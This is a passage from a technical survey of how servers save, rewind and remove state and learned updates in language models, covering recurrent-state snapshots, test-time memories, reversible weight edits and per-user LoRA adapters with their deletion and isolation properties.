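At 256 simultaneous requests, ReplaySSM made ordinary decoding 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast as a tuned version of vLLM on four hybrid models. With speculative decoding, it reached about 1.8 times vLLM's throughput on two models of roughly 120 billion weights. The speedup depends on the server being busy. With a single request, ordinary decoding was 1% to 4% slower than vLLM because moving the table was not the bottleneck. Earlier methods that replayed updates were at most a few percent faster than snapshots on a busy server, because they still read or wrote the table extra times to recover it. GLM-5.3-Flash uses ReplaySSM in production, and vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM have integrated it.

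Rebuilding the table this way gives outputs that match those of the usual method only up to rounding, not bit for bit, because the program adds the same terms in a different order.

Rounding also matters when a server stores the table in fewer bits. Liou and colleagues tested a 4-bit format on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell by 13 points on average when the program used the same 4-bit checkpoint to answer and to continue, but by only 2.4 points when it answered from a 4-bit copy and continued from a 16-bit one. In the first case, each rounding error became part of the next checkpoint, and the damage was greatest in long replies. As with the four-byte weights in training, the copy used to continue learning needs more precision than the copy used to answer.

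Ghantasala extends the idea to draft trees, in which the small model proposes several alternatives for each position. Snapshots become impractical because branches cannot share them, and the largest tree tested, with 39 draft tokens, would have needed 40 copies of the state. TreeWY solves for all the corrections u at once and rebuilds only the accepted table. The wider tree raised the average number of tokens per check from 3.23 to 3.58, but it was not yet faster overall because of the extra work.

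### Where to save a shared beginning

A 16-token buffer doesn't reach back far enough when a new request has to resume from a point thousands of tokens earlier. The server needs longer-lived snapshots for this, and it has to predict where future requests will branch off.

Chen and colleagues studied a phone assistant that alternates between reading the screen and tapping a control. Each request repeats the instructions but changes the recent history. The widely used program llama.cpp saves snapshots at message boundaries and near the end of the prompt, which suits a chat that continues from where it stopped. For the assistant, these points were usually too early or too late, so the program reprocessed an average of 111 shared tokens per request. Tandem instead saves a snapshot where two consecutive prompts diverge, provided this is at least 32 tokens past the snapshot it has just restored.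 It needed a new snapshot in only 10 of 60 requests. The average number of tokens to process fell from 539 to 443, close to the 428 that a pure attention cache would have allowed.

A saved state can also be wrong. On the phone's processor, one part of the program wrote data directly to main memory while another read an outdated copy from a cache, so a snapshot could contain the state of a different layer. Chen and colleagues fixed this by clearing the outdated copy before each read. A hash of the snapshot would not have caught the error, because a hash can only reveal changes made after it is taken.

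*Tail-Replay* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses no snapshots of the tables. It starts from an empty table and replays only the last 5% to 10% of the shared text, relying on decay to make earlier tokens unimportant. With a decay of 0.9, a token's contribution falls to less than 0.003% after 100 further tokens. On texts of about 32,000 tokens, replaying 5% produced the first word of the reply 9 to 14 times sooner than rereading everything. Across three models and two sets of long-text tests, quality stayed between 92.8% and 99.9% of normal. The rebuilt table is approximate, and it is least reliable for information from early in the text that a slowly decaying table would still hold. The method is therefore unsuitable for reproducing a state that someone has tested.

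### Memories that are small networks

In *Titans* (2025), the memory is a small neural network in place of a table. The model changes its weights W by gradient descent with momentum and weight decay while it reads. Roughly, each update is

m ← η m − θ g

W ← (1 − α) W + m

where g is the gradient, m is the momentum carried over from earlier updates, θ is the step size, and η and α control how fast the momentum and the memory fade. Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* describes the gradient as a measure of surprise. If the memory already expects an animal and the next word is "cat", the gradient is small and little changes.

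As with Adam's averages, a snapshot has to include m as well as W. With η at 0.9, unchanged gradients and a memory that fades very slowly, losing an m of 0.02 eventually shifts the weight by 0.18, nine times the lost value. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) defines a test-time training layer broadly enough that its hidden state can include the optimizer's values along with the weights.

Other parts of the model have to match the saved memory. Titans combines the memory with attention over a limited window of recent text, so the program also needs the attention cache for that window and the current position in the text. Some implementations update the memory once per chunk of tokens, so a program that stops in the middle of a chunk must keep the tokens not yet used in an update. *titans pytorch*, an unofficial version, uses chunks of 64 tokens in its example. The slow weights must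 also be the same, because they determine what the numbers in the memory mean.

A model may have no learning-rate schedule to save. In *ParaTTT* (2026), where the memory is a network of several layers, the slow weights compute the decay and each layer's learning rate from every token.

Snapshots can also improve the model's recall. A fixed-size memory overwrites old material, so *Memory Caching* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps copies of the memory from earlier in the text for the model to consult later. During training, Kim and Kothari ask a question on a temporary copy of the memory and then discard the copy, so the question and its answer never enter the main stream. An evaluator could use the same method to test a model that learns from everything it reads, so that the model doesn't learn the test.

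### Keeping the memory after the session

These memories are transient by default. In *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026), for instance, a robot's fast weights are reset for every episode. To make such a memory persistent, a program would only have to save it under the user's name and load it at the start of the next session. The unofficial Titans code returns the memory's state as an object that a program could save. In the Titans design, "persistent memory" refers to a separate set of weights that stay fixed during use.

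Prefix caches also keep states on a server between requests, but only to avoid repeating work. The server loads a cached state when a new request begins with the same text, so the state gives the model no information that the request doesn't already contain. A memory saved for a user would carry information into requests that do not contain it, and deleting the old conversation would not remove that information from the memory.

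No published system appears to save and rewind a fast-weight memory for real users. The closest work is a research paper, *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026), which describes a program that keeps a fixed-size state for each user, updates it after every session, and converts it into an adapter when the user asks something. Because a fixed-size state cannot keep every exact date and name, the program also retrieves passages from old conversations.

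In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, Jeong (2026) tested six designs for carrying a memory through 30 sessions of recorded conversation, using a frozen model with 3 billion weights. One design was a table similar to Gated DeltaNet's but without the erasure. With the larger of two memory sizes, all six recalled something from earlier sessions, and the table did best. With a memory a tenth of that size, three collapsed. Jeong calls the work, which used one model and one dataset, a pilot study.

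It is also uncertain how useful a saved memory would be. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that updating the memory was not enough for useful learning when the rest of the model stayed frozen, so an operator probably cannot just attach a memory to an existing model. Kim and Kothari trained the slow weights of a 760-million-weight model to keep facts available for later questions. On texts of about 8,000 tokens, the model answered 19.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% after ordinary training on the same events.

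Decay also limits how long information stays in the memory. With a decay factor of 0.9 per token, almost nothing from the last session would remain after the first few sentences of the next, unless later tokens had renewed it. With a factor of 0.9999, 37% would remain after 10,000 tokens. Because the model computes the decay from the text, an operator cannot know in advance how long a user's details or a harmful instruction would last in a memory that nobody resets.

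## How can one update be removed from the weights?

An operator who rolls back to a snapshot loses everything the model has learned since. Often only one update needs to be removed, such as one trained on a batch of wrong facts or on the conversations of a customer who has withdrawn consent. Removing that update alone is easy if its weight changes are still stored in a separate file. It is harder once someone has added them to the base weights, and harder still if the model has kept learning after that.

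### Switching off an adapter, or merging it

Removing an unmerged LoRA adapter is exact and immediate, because the program only has to leave out the term BAx.

The operator may still prefer to merge the adapter, because the extra term adds a little time for every token and one file is easier to distribute than two. Subtracting BA from the merged table may not return exactly W₀, because computers round the results of arithmetic.

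In BF16, the representable numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.00390625 apart, and between 1 and 2 the gap is twice as wide. Suppose a weight is 0.99609375 and the adapter adds 0.006:

0.99609375 + 0.006 = 1.00209375, which rounds to 1.0

1.0 − 0.006 = 0.994, which rounds to 0.9921875

The weight ends up one representable number below where it started. A weight that started at 0.9921875 would also have become 1.0 after the merge, so the merged weight and the adapter aren't enough to determine the starting value. Subtraction can also change a weight that the merge left unchanged. Adding 0.0015 to 0.5 rounds back to 0.5, but subtracting 0.0015 gives 0.498046875, because the representable numbers just below 0.5 are closer together than those just above it.

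Errors of this size may not affect the model's replies noticeably, but the hash of the weights no longer matches that of the tested base model. The simple remedy is to keep the base weights and reload them. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, describe a small model that picks one of several declared options. They keep both the base weights θ₀ and the trained weights θ₁, and they serve

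θ = θ₀ + λ (θ₁ − θ₀)

where λ is a single number between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 returns the base model bit for bit, and intermediate values weaken the adaptation without removing it. The operator has to store two full sets of weights, and the setting controls the whole adaptation at once.

### A 4-bit weight as an interval

A technique called in-cell learning uses rounding to make a merge reversible. It applies to models compressed to four bits per weight, which allows 16 possible codes, each standing for a fixed level. In most of the experiments, every block of 64 weights shares a scale, which stretches the 16 levels to fit the weights in that block. Compression replaces each original weight with the code of the nearest level. All the weights in an interval, called a cell, therefore get the same code, and the file does not record where in the cell the original weight was.

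Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, use this unrecorded position to hold new knowledge. They leave all the codes and scales alone and train only the position of each weight within its cell:

w = ŵ + M tanh(s BAᵀ)

ŵ is the weight's value in the released file. M, the room, is the distance from ŵ to the nearer edge of the cell, minus a small safety margin. B and A are thin tables like those of a LoRA adapter, s is a fixed number (usually 40), and each weight uses its own entry of the product BAᵀ. Because tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, the weight can never move further than M from ŵ, whatever values training gives A and B.

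Suppose the levels near a weight are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and its stored value is 0.10. The edges of its cell lie halfway to the neighbouring levels, at 0.09 and 0.11. With a margin of 1% of the cell's width on each side, the weight has room to move 0.0098 in either direction. If s times the entry of BAᵀ is 0.5, its tanh is about 0.46 and the weight becomes 0.1045. If training raises that quantity to 50, the weight reaches only about 0.1098. In both cases the nearest level is 0.10, so rounding returns the original code.

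Because tanh and M act on each entry separately, the change is not limited to a low rank, as a LoRA update is. In a test with a 512 by 512 matrix, a product BAᵀ of rank 16 produced a change of rank 512.

After each update, the program rounds every changed weight to a code and compares it with the code in the released file. The codes are whole numbers, so the comparison needs no tolerance. The program must round with the released scales. An ordinary compression program would compute a new scale from the largest weight in each block. If that weight had moved 5% further from zero, all the levels would stretch by 5%, and the boundary between the levels 0.10 and 0.12 would shift from 0.11 to 0.1155. A weight of 0.112 would then get a different code even though it had not changed.

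The operator stores A and B in a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB for models with 27 to 31 billion weights. To remove the update, the program stops adding the tanh term and uses ŵ again. Liu and colleagues describe this as subtraction, but the program never has to subtract anything from a rounded weight. If someone has merged the update, the program can still recover ŵ exactly by rounding the merged weights to their codes, even though rounding caused the error in the BF16 example.

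The program still has to store the merged weights precisely enough to keep them in their cells. The first attempt on a model with 8 billion weights failed because some blocks had extremely small scales, which made their cells too narrow for the two-byte format used to store the weights. In a controlled repeat, 37,443 weights left their cells after one update with two-byte storage, and none did with four-byte storage. The program now checks the scales beforehand and freezes the weights in such blocks, which in this model came to 272,192 weights, or 0.004% of the trainable weights.

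### How much fits inside the cells

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 291 real facts about subjects such as drug approvals, Formula One races and lottery draws. They trained models on statements of the facts and tested recall with 507 prompts worded differently. The updated 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, with up to 32 billion weights, answered 83% to 99% of the prompts correctly. Before the update, six of the models had answered fewer than 2% correctly, and the three largest were not tested. A model with 1.7 billion weights recalled all 99 lottery draws, which can't be worked out from general knowledge.

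Liu and colleagues also used the same model for a comparison with ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank. They measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text, on LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages not used in training.

| How the model holds the facts | Facts recalled | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Released codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 1.6% | 28.7 | The original |
| In-cell update | 93.3% | 43.6 | Unchanged |
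| Unmerged LoRA | 95.5% | 44.1 | Unchanged |
| Merged LoRA | 90.9% | 35.5 | Changed |

The differences in recall are no larger than the variation between runs. The in-cell update harmed general prediction about as much as the unmerged adapter did, while the merged adapter did less harm but changed the released file. An operator who is willing to leave an adapter unmerged therefore gains little from the new method. Its advantages are that the update can survive a merge and that the limit on how far each weight can move is known before training starts. The research code also takes about twice as long as the base model to process a request.

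### What happens after several updates

Liu and colleagues also applied updates one after another. Each update starts where the last one ended, and its room is the distance from there to the nearer edge. In the earlier example, a weight that has moved from 0.10 to 0.1045 has 0.0053 of room left, compared with 0.0098 at the start.

In two runs, Liu and colleagues taught a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights six batches of 500 invented facts. Half of the training material for each later batch came from earlier batches, which helped the model remember them. After each of the six updates in both runs, all 6.9 billion weights checked returned their stored codes. The program also re-quantized the model after the second and fourth batches, computing new codes and scales from the current weights and starting again with an empty update. This changed about a third of the codes each time. Liu and colleagues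 describe all six checks as returning the vendor's codes, but after the first re-quantization the codes returned can only be those in the new file.

They recorded one kind of exception. In each of two long runs on the 1.7-billion-weight model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update. The formula rules this out in exact arithmetic, so they attribute it to rounding close to the cell's edge. An operator who had kept the released file could still have restored it, but one who relied on rounding the merged weights would have got a file with one wrong code and a different hash. Both failures occurred without re-quantization, but three similar runs without it had no failures. The two runs with re-quantization had none either, but two runs are too few to show that it prevents the problem.

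The 8-billion-weight models kept at least 92.8% of what they had first learned from each earlier batch. But they became worse at learning new facts, a decline researchers call a loss of plasticity. In the first run, the model learned 76% of the first batch and 38% of the sixth. In the second run, the figures were 82% and 45%.

Part of the reason is that the room shrinks. In the 1.7-billion-weight runs with the standard settings, each update left a fraction β of the previous room, usually between 0.78 and 0.85. If the amount learned is proportional to the room, and the first batch yields a, then the total over any number of updates cannot exceed

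a + aβ + aβ² + ... = a / (1 − β)

In one run, a was 50.9% of a batch and β was 0.825, so the limit was about 2.9 batches, or roughly 1,450 facts. The proportionality is only approximate. In a control run where the room never shrank, the loss of plasticity was still about three quarters as large. The main cause seems to be the tanh function, which is almost flat near its limits. Once a weight is close to the edge of its range, its gradient nearly disappears and it stops responding to training. In one run this was happening at the sixth update with 40% of the room left, so an operator cannot tell from the remaining room when a model will stop learning.

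Re-quantizing restores the room but reduces accuracy. Across five occasions in three runs, it lowered average accuracy on four standard tests by 0.80 points, with an uncertainty of 0.24. The loss was about the same whether 1% or 35% of the codes changed. Writing the facts reduced accuracy more. In the first run with an 8-billion-weight model, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a short text, fell by 13.7 points over the six batches, including 8.2 points in the first batch.

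Re-quantizing also builds the earlier updates into the new codes, so discarding the current update restores the re-quantized file, not the original release. To remove an earlier update, the operator needs the file from before re-quantizing.

### What the integer check cannot show

Liu and colleagues state that test results for the released file do not carry over to the updated model. The check shows that the operator can recover the tested weights exactly, but the operator has to test the model again after each update to find out how it behaves while the update is active.

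In one of their comparisons, they trained an ordinary LoRA adapter at too high a learning rate, merged it into a model with 4 billion weights, and moved every weight that had left its cell back to the cell's edge. The resulting model passed the integer check on all weights, but its perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text had risen from 9.33 to 3.2 million, and it recalled none of the facts. Updates trained with the tanh formula never collapsed like this in the experiments, but passing the check does not guarantee that they won't.

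An update confined to its cells can also introduce false facts as easily as true ones. The model's weights depend on both the codes and the scales, so an operator who records only a hash of the codes would miss a change in the scales that produced a different model.

### Removing an early update but keeping later ones

Suppose a model has received two updates and the operator wants to remove only the first. Even if the operator has saved both deltas, subtracting the first does not give the model that would have existed without it, because the second update was calculated from weights that already included the first.

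A single weight is enough to show this. It starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the loss is ½(w − target)², so the gradient is w − target. The program trains it towards 1 and then towards −1:

First update: 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5

Second update: 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = −0.25

Subtracting the first update, which was +0.5, gives −0.75. If the first update had never happened, the second would have started from 0:

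0 − 0.5 × (0 + 1) = −0.5

The second update moved the weight by −0.75. Of this, −0.5 came from the new target and −0.25 undid half of the first update. Subtracting the whole first update therefore removes that half twice. More precise arithmetic would not fix this error, because rounding does not cause it.

The error grows as training continues. In this example, each later step halves what remains of the first update, so after ten steps only 0.1% of it is left in the weight, and almost all of the 0.5 subtracted would be error. Real training uses much smaller steps but many more of them. With a step size of 0.001, one later step overwrites 0.1% of the first update, and a thousand steps overwrite 63%. In a language model, the share overwritten would also vary across the weights, so the operator could not correct the error by scaling down the subtraction by a single factor.

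In the in-cell runs, the later updates also included training sentences from earlier batches. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, this repetition raised the share of the first batch that survived five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8%. The model evidently relearned much of the first batch from the later updates, so removing only the first update would probably leave many of its facts in the model. The runs did not include a rollback, so it is unclear how many would remain.

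Replaying the log without the unwanted examples gives an exact result but can require repeating nearly all the later training. Another solution is to train each update separately from the same base. In the one-weight example, the two separate updates would be +0.5 and −0.5, and subtracting the first would leave exactly −0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried this by dividing the room in each cell among several writers. Each writer trains an update that uses only its own share, so the sum of all the updates stays inside the cell and the operator can withdraw any one of them. They also trained each update not to change the model's predictions on unrelated text. When one writer supplied medical facts and another the rest, the model recalled 92.9% of the facts on average with each writer's update alone and 86.6% with both. With four writers, recall fell to 50.7%, and only 2.6% of the worst-affected writer's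 facts survived. With eight writers, the model recalled almost none of the facts. The order of the updates no longer mattered, but they interfered with each other when the model used them together.

### Edits behind deletable keys

This interference disappears if the model uses only one update at a time. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, built a system called SoLA on this principle. It gives each edit its own LoRA adapter of rank 4 and works as follows:

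1. The program trains a new adapter for the edit while the base weights and all earlier adapters stay frozen.
2. It stores a key for each training example, which is the list of activations that the model computes for the last token of the input.
3. When a new question arrives, the program computes the same kind of list and finds the nearest stored key. If the distance is below 0.01, it uses the adapter that belongs to that key. Otherwise it uses only the base weights.

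To undo an edit, the operator deletes its keys. The program then no longer finds the edit's adapter, so the model answers using its base weights. Since no adapter builds on another, the operator can undo edits in any order.

Luo and colleagues tested SoLA on a small model that sorts documents from the US Supreme Court into topics, some of which had changed. SoLA reached 97% accuracy on the edited documents and 95% on the others, compared with 96% and 92% for MELO, the best earlier method in the comparison. On factual questions, SoLA scored 0.73 out of 1 for edited answers and 0.99 for separate questions that the edits were not meant to affect.

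The evidence for rollback is much thinner, consisting of five example questions. Before editing, the model gave 6 April 2017 as the date of the 2015 Bahrain Grand Prix. After the edit it correctly gave 19 April 2015, and after the operator deleted the key it gave 6 April 2017 again. Deleting three other keys also brought back the old wrong answers. The fifth edit, whose key was not deleted, still worked. In principle, deleting hundreds of keys should be no different from deleting four, but Luo and colleagues do not report such a test.

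SoLA also depends on matching questions to the right keys. A paraphrase whose activations are slightly too far from the key gets the old answer, and an unrelated question that happens to be close enough gets the wrong adapter. When Liu and colleagues gave GRACE, a related method from 2023, all 507 of their test prompts as edits, it answered 91.1% correctly overall but none in two of the eight subject areas, because prompts built on the same template had keys so close together that later edits displaced earlier ones. SoLA never moves or replaces its keys, which should avoid that failure, but similar questions could still lead to the wrong adapter.

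Luo and colleagues call SoLA the first reversible method of model editing. This is doubtful, because Liu and colleagues note that GRACE already kept its edits in a table from which an operator can remove them. Deleting a key in SoLA leaves the adapter on disk, so an operator who has to erase the information must delete that file too.

### Reversing edits without the original model

Keys only help an operator who set them up before making the edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where someone has written facts directly into the weights and the operator has neither the original model nor a log. The operator does know which facts to reverse, perhaps from a program that detects edits, and wants to keep the others.

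The method relies on singular value decomposition, which splits a table of weights into a sum of simple layers:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each u and v is a vector of length 1, and each σ gives the size of its layer. The layers are ordered from largest to smallest. Earlier research found that common editing methods leave most of their changes in the largest layers. Removing those layers reverses the edits, but it reverses all of them at once.

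Jiang and colleagues therefore shrink individual numbers within the largest layers. They multiply each entry of u and v by a gate between 0 and 1, then rescale each list to its original length. For example, if u is (0.8, 0.6) and the gates are 1 and almost 0, u becomes approximately (1, 0). They train the gates so that the model's answers about the selected facts match those of a reference copy without the largest layers. A penalty discourages changes to how the model processes other words in the prompt. The result is an approximation, and the method does not try to recover the old weights number by number.

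The main experiments reversed either one or 50 of 100 facts that had been written into a model. They measured how often the model's next token matched the original model's for the reversed facts, and the edited model's for the facts meant to be kept. On LLaMA3-8B, with facts from the CounterFact collection and an editing method called SimIE, agreement on the kept facts was 92.7% after one reversal and 80% after 50. The table shows the results of 50 reversals on the same model and collection for four editing methods, and for a simpler alternative that edits the unwanted facts a second time to push the answers back towards the reference copy.

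| Original editing method | Kept facts, gates | Reversed facts, gates | Kept facts, second edit | Reversed facts, second edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 84% | 76% | 91% | 76% |
| SimIE | 80% | 74% | 91% | 74% |
| MEMIT | 55% | 59% | 77% | 59% |
| AlphaEdit | 57% | 50% | 79% | 51% |

With MEMIT, reversing half of the edits changed the model's next token for 45% of the facts it was supposed to keep. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers of the model, which may make individual facts harder to separate. The second edit preserved more of the kept facts in all four cases and reversed the others about as well. On ZsRE, another collection of facts, the gates often did better. For SimIE edits to LLaMA3-8B, the gates preserved 85% of the kept facts and reversed 67% of the unwanted ones, while the second edit preserved 61% and reversed 76%.

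Some of the failures come from the reference copy. For the SimIE edits on CounterFact, the copy agreed with the original model on only 72% of the facts to be reversed, so even a perfect imitation of the copy would have been wrong on the other 28%. An operator who had kept the base model could use that model's answers as the target instead.

The two measures also do not resolve the order problem, because neither compares the result with a model that never received the unwanted edits. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to a moderate number of edits, all made with methods that write individual facts into chosen tables. Continuous training on users' conversations changes weights throughout the model and teaches it many things at once. These experiments do not show that gates could pick out one customer's share of those changes.

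## Does a separate adapter for each user contain the change?

An operator who gives each customer a separate adapter from the start never has to isolate one customer's effect on the shared weights. How well the adapters contain a change depends on what else the customers share, which is often more than is apparent from the design.

### How one base model serves thousands of adapters

For a thousand users, merged copies of an 8-billion-weight model would take up 16 TB. A thousand unmerged rank-16 adapters take up 84 GB and can all share one copy of the base model.

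Suppose Ana and Ben send requests at the same moment. In each layer, the server needs

Ana: W₀x₁ + B₁A₁x₁

Ben: W₀x₂ + B₂A₂x₂

*InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes the usual approach. The server multiplies both inputs by W₀ in one operation, then computes each request's adapter term and adds it to that request's result. The adapter terms add little computation because their tables are thin.

A GPU's memory can't hold thousands of adapters alongside the model. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that keeps all the adapters in the server's larger main memory and copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs. While that batch runs, the system checks the queue and fetches adapters for the next one. With rank-8 adapters on a 7-billion-weight Llama model, one GPU handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. When each adapter was instead merged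 into its own copy of the model, the GPU handled 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100.

*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reviews 62 research systems and the main serving programs. vLLM and SGLang can load and unload adapters while running, and vLLM makes room by dropping the adapter that has gone unused the longest. In almost every system, the request has to name its adapter, so the application in front of the server must look up the right one for each user.

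### One private adapter per user

The idea of a private adapter for everyone goes back to Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. Their method, One PEFT Per User or OPPU, has two stages:

1. The program trains an adapter for a task, such as tagging films, on the data of many other users and merges it into the base model.
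2. It freezes the result and trains a new adapter on one user's own history.

Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on Llama-2-7B with the 100 users who had the longest histories. In tagging films, private adapters raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0%. Adding one relevant item from the user's history to the context instead gave 58.7%, and combining a private adapter with four such items gave 64.5%. The adapters hardly helped with news headlines. Private adapters did better when the user's history contained nothing close to the question. In choosing citations, adding an unhelpful item to the context lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 62.6%, while private adapters trained on similarly unhelpful items raised it to 68.3%.

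Tan and colleagues present the design as a way for people to own their models, but it is also useful to an operator. Training on Ana's data cannot change Ben's adapter, because no gradient from her data reaches it. A fault in Ana's adapter affects only her, and the operator can forget her by deleting her adapter file.

This is true of the private adapter, but Ana's model also contains the task adapter from the first stage. Tan and colleagues kept their test users out of that stage, and a company could do the same, for example by training the task adapter on paid volunteers. But *PLUME* (2026) describes OPPU's first stage as training on the data of all users combined. In that version, Ana's data alters the weights Ben uses, and deleting her file doesn't undo this. To remove its influence, the operator would have to train a new task adapter without her data, then retrain or at least retest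 every private adapter, because they were all fitted to the old one.

### How much of an adapter is personal?

Tan and colleagues noticed that different users' adapters resemble each other. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, examined this more closely. From one group of users' adapters they extracted the most common directions in which the adapters push a layer's output. They then measured how much of other users' updates lay along those directions:

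coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

D is a user's update BA, Q holds the common directions, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. If an update were just (3, 4) and the only common direction were the second position, the coverage would be 16/25, or 64%.

Across four tasks, 32 directions out of a possible 4,096 covered 54.1% to 67.9% of the updates of users who were left out when the directions were chosen. Random directions covered 0.78%. To test how much of this overlap came from similarities between real people, Sui and colleagues shuffled the training examples among invented users and trained adapters for them. Directions from the invented users still covered 37.7% to 53.6% of the real users' updates. Much of the overlap seems to come from the task and the training method, while grouping the examples by real person added 14 to 21 percentage points.

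The program trained the private adapters separately, so their similarity doesn't mean that half of Ana's adapter contains other people's data. Coverage measures the size of a change, not its effect on replies, so the small remainder could hold what is most distinctive about her.

The overlap suggests that private adapters store much the same thing many times over. Sui and colleagues therefore built a system with a shared bank of 32 small updates. It uses a person's history and current question to choose and mix four of them, then applies a correction controlled by eight numbers fitted to that person. They compared it with OPPU, which gives each person a private adapter of 4.19 million weights. For 1,024 users, the new system needs about 151 MB, compared with 8.6 GB for OPPU. It also scored higher on all six tasks in the main comparison, with 64.5% against 61.9% on film tags.

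To delete a new user's data, the operator removes the eight numbers and the history. But the people whose data trained the bank have no separate file to delete, and their data affects the results for every user. The system saves storage by moving most of what it learns into shared weights, where it is harder to remove.

Other methods reuse adapters directly. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one, Per-Pcs, in which users share pieces of their adapters and assemble new adapters from them. If Ben's adapter includes a piece of Ana's, deleting Ana's file does not remove that piece from Ben's. To remove it, the operator would need a record of which adapters contain each piece.

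### Averaging, caches and misrouted requests

Averaging mixes users' changes more thoroughly. If a program averages only the thin tables of Ana's and Ben's adapters, their product is

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

Two of the four terms combine one of Ana's tables with one of Ben's, and neither user's training produced those terms. If all the original tables still exist, the operator can rebuild the average without Ana's. But once training continues from the average, later updates depend on her data, and subtracting her share leaves the error described for successive updates.

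Users can also affect each other without any change to their weights. An adapter changes the keys and values that attention layers cache, so a cache computed with one adapter is generally invalid for another, as Kliukovkin notes. Suppose Ana and Ben have separate adapters but start from the same company instructions. If the server looked up caches by text alone, Ben might get a reply computed partly with Ana's adapter. The server must therefore label each cache with the adapter as well as the text. *CacheReforge* (2026) adds that the label must include the adapter's version, because a cache from before an update no longer matches the current weights.

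Some systems deliberately share caches between adapters to avoid processing the same text repeatedly. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) studies how well this sharing preserves quality. Kliukovkin found nine systems that address this problem, and eight of them either give approximate results or require specially trained adapters.

There is little evidence on how often such mixing happens in real services. Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model requests that identifies the adapter used. Among systems with a reported number of adapters for the main experiment, the median was only 20. Twelve systems were tested only with adapters filled with random numbers, which are enough to measure speed but cannot show whether what one user taught the model turns up in another user's replies.

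### Tying access and deletion to adapters

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2024) uses separate adapters to enforce permissions. It divides an organization's documents into groups by who may read them and trains one adapter per group. For each question, a small program called a router ranks the adapters by relevance and excludes any that the user may not use. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a hospital finance employee both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on patient records, and the finance employee's answer draws on payroll and supply costs.

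To remove a document, the operator retrains only the adapter that learned from it. This took up to 80 times less computing than retraining on the whole collection.

Fleshman and Van Durme tested the method on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a group. They gave a model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Low perplexity suggests that the model has learned the page.

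| Base model | User may use the right adapter | User may not | Before deleting the page | After deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

The access columns include the router's mistakes, while the deletion columns always use the correct adapter. The router's first choice was correct only 69% to 81% of the time. Because the program applies permissions before the final choice, a mistake gives the user a worse answer but not a forbidden one. Combining adapters worked badly. Using the two most relevant adapters instead of one raised Gemma's perplexity from 3.1 to 588.

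Training a new adapter without the deleted page completely removes its influence on the adapter. But the base model's original training data may have included the same page. The operator may also need to refit the router, which is trained on sample documents from each group. Fleshman and Van Durme point out that federated learning, which trains on separate collections and averages the results into one model, offers neither access control nor deletion.

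Deleting a private adapter also requires removing the copies that servers hold in memory. An adapter can carry traces of its training data, so an operator should protect the adapter as carefully as the data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) and *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) investigate such traces.

### How far one adapter can drift

Giving each user a separate adapter limits how many people a bad update affects, but one person's adapter can still deteriorate badly. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained a single rank-8 adapter on one task after another, as an assistant on someone's laptop might learn. They used three models with about a billion weights each and 500 examples per task. The tasks were classifying statements by central banks, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic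 problems. After each stage they saved a snapshot and tested it on all three tasks. They ran the experiment with three random seeds, and also with the tasks in reverse order.

They measured drift on a fixed set of prompts that they never used for training, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the sum over all possible next tokens of p × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the adapted model gives a token, and p₀ is the probability that the base model gives it. The program computes p₀ with the adapter switched off. If the adapted model gives a token a probability of 100% and the base model gives it 5%, the KL divergence is about 3. If the base model gives it 0.03%, the divergence is about 8.

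| Model | Average accuracy, base | After central banks | After science | After arithmetic | Final KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 52% | 44% | 32% | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38% | 52% | 61% | 59% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43% | 54% | 58% | 49% | 3.8 |

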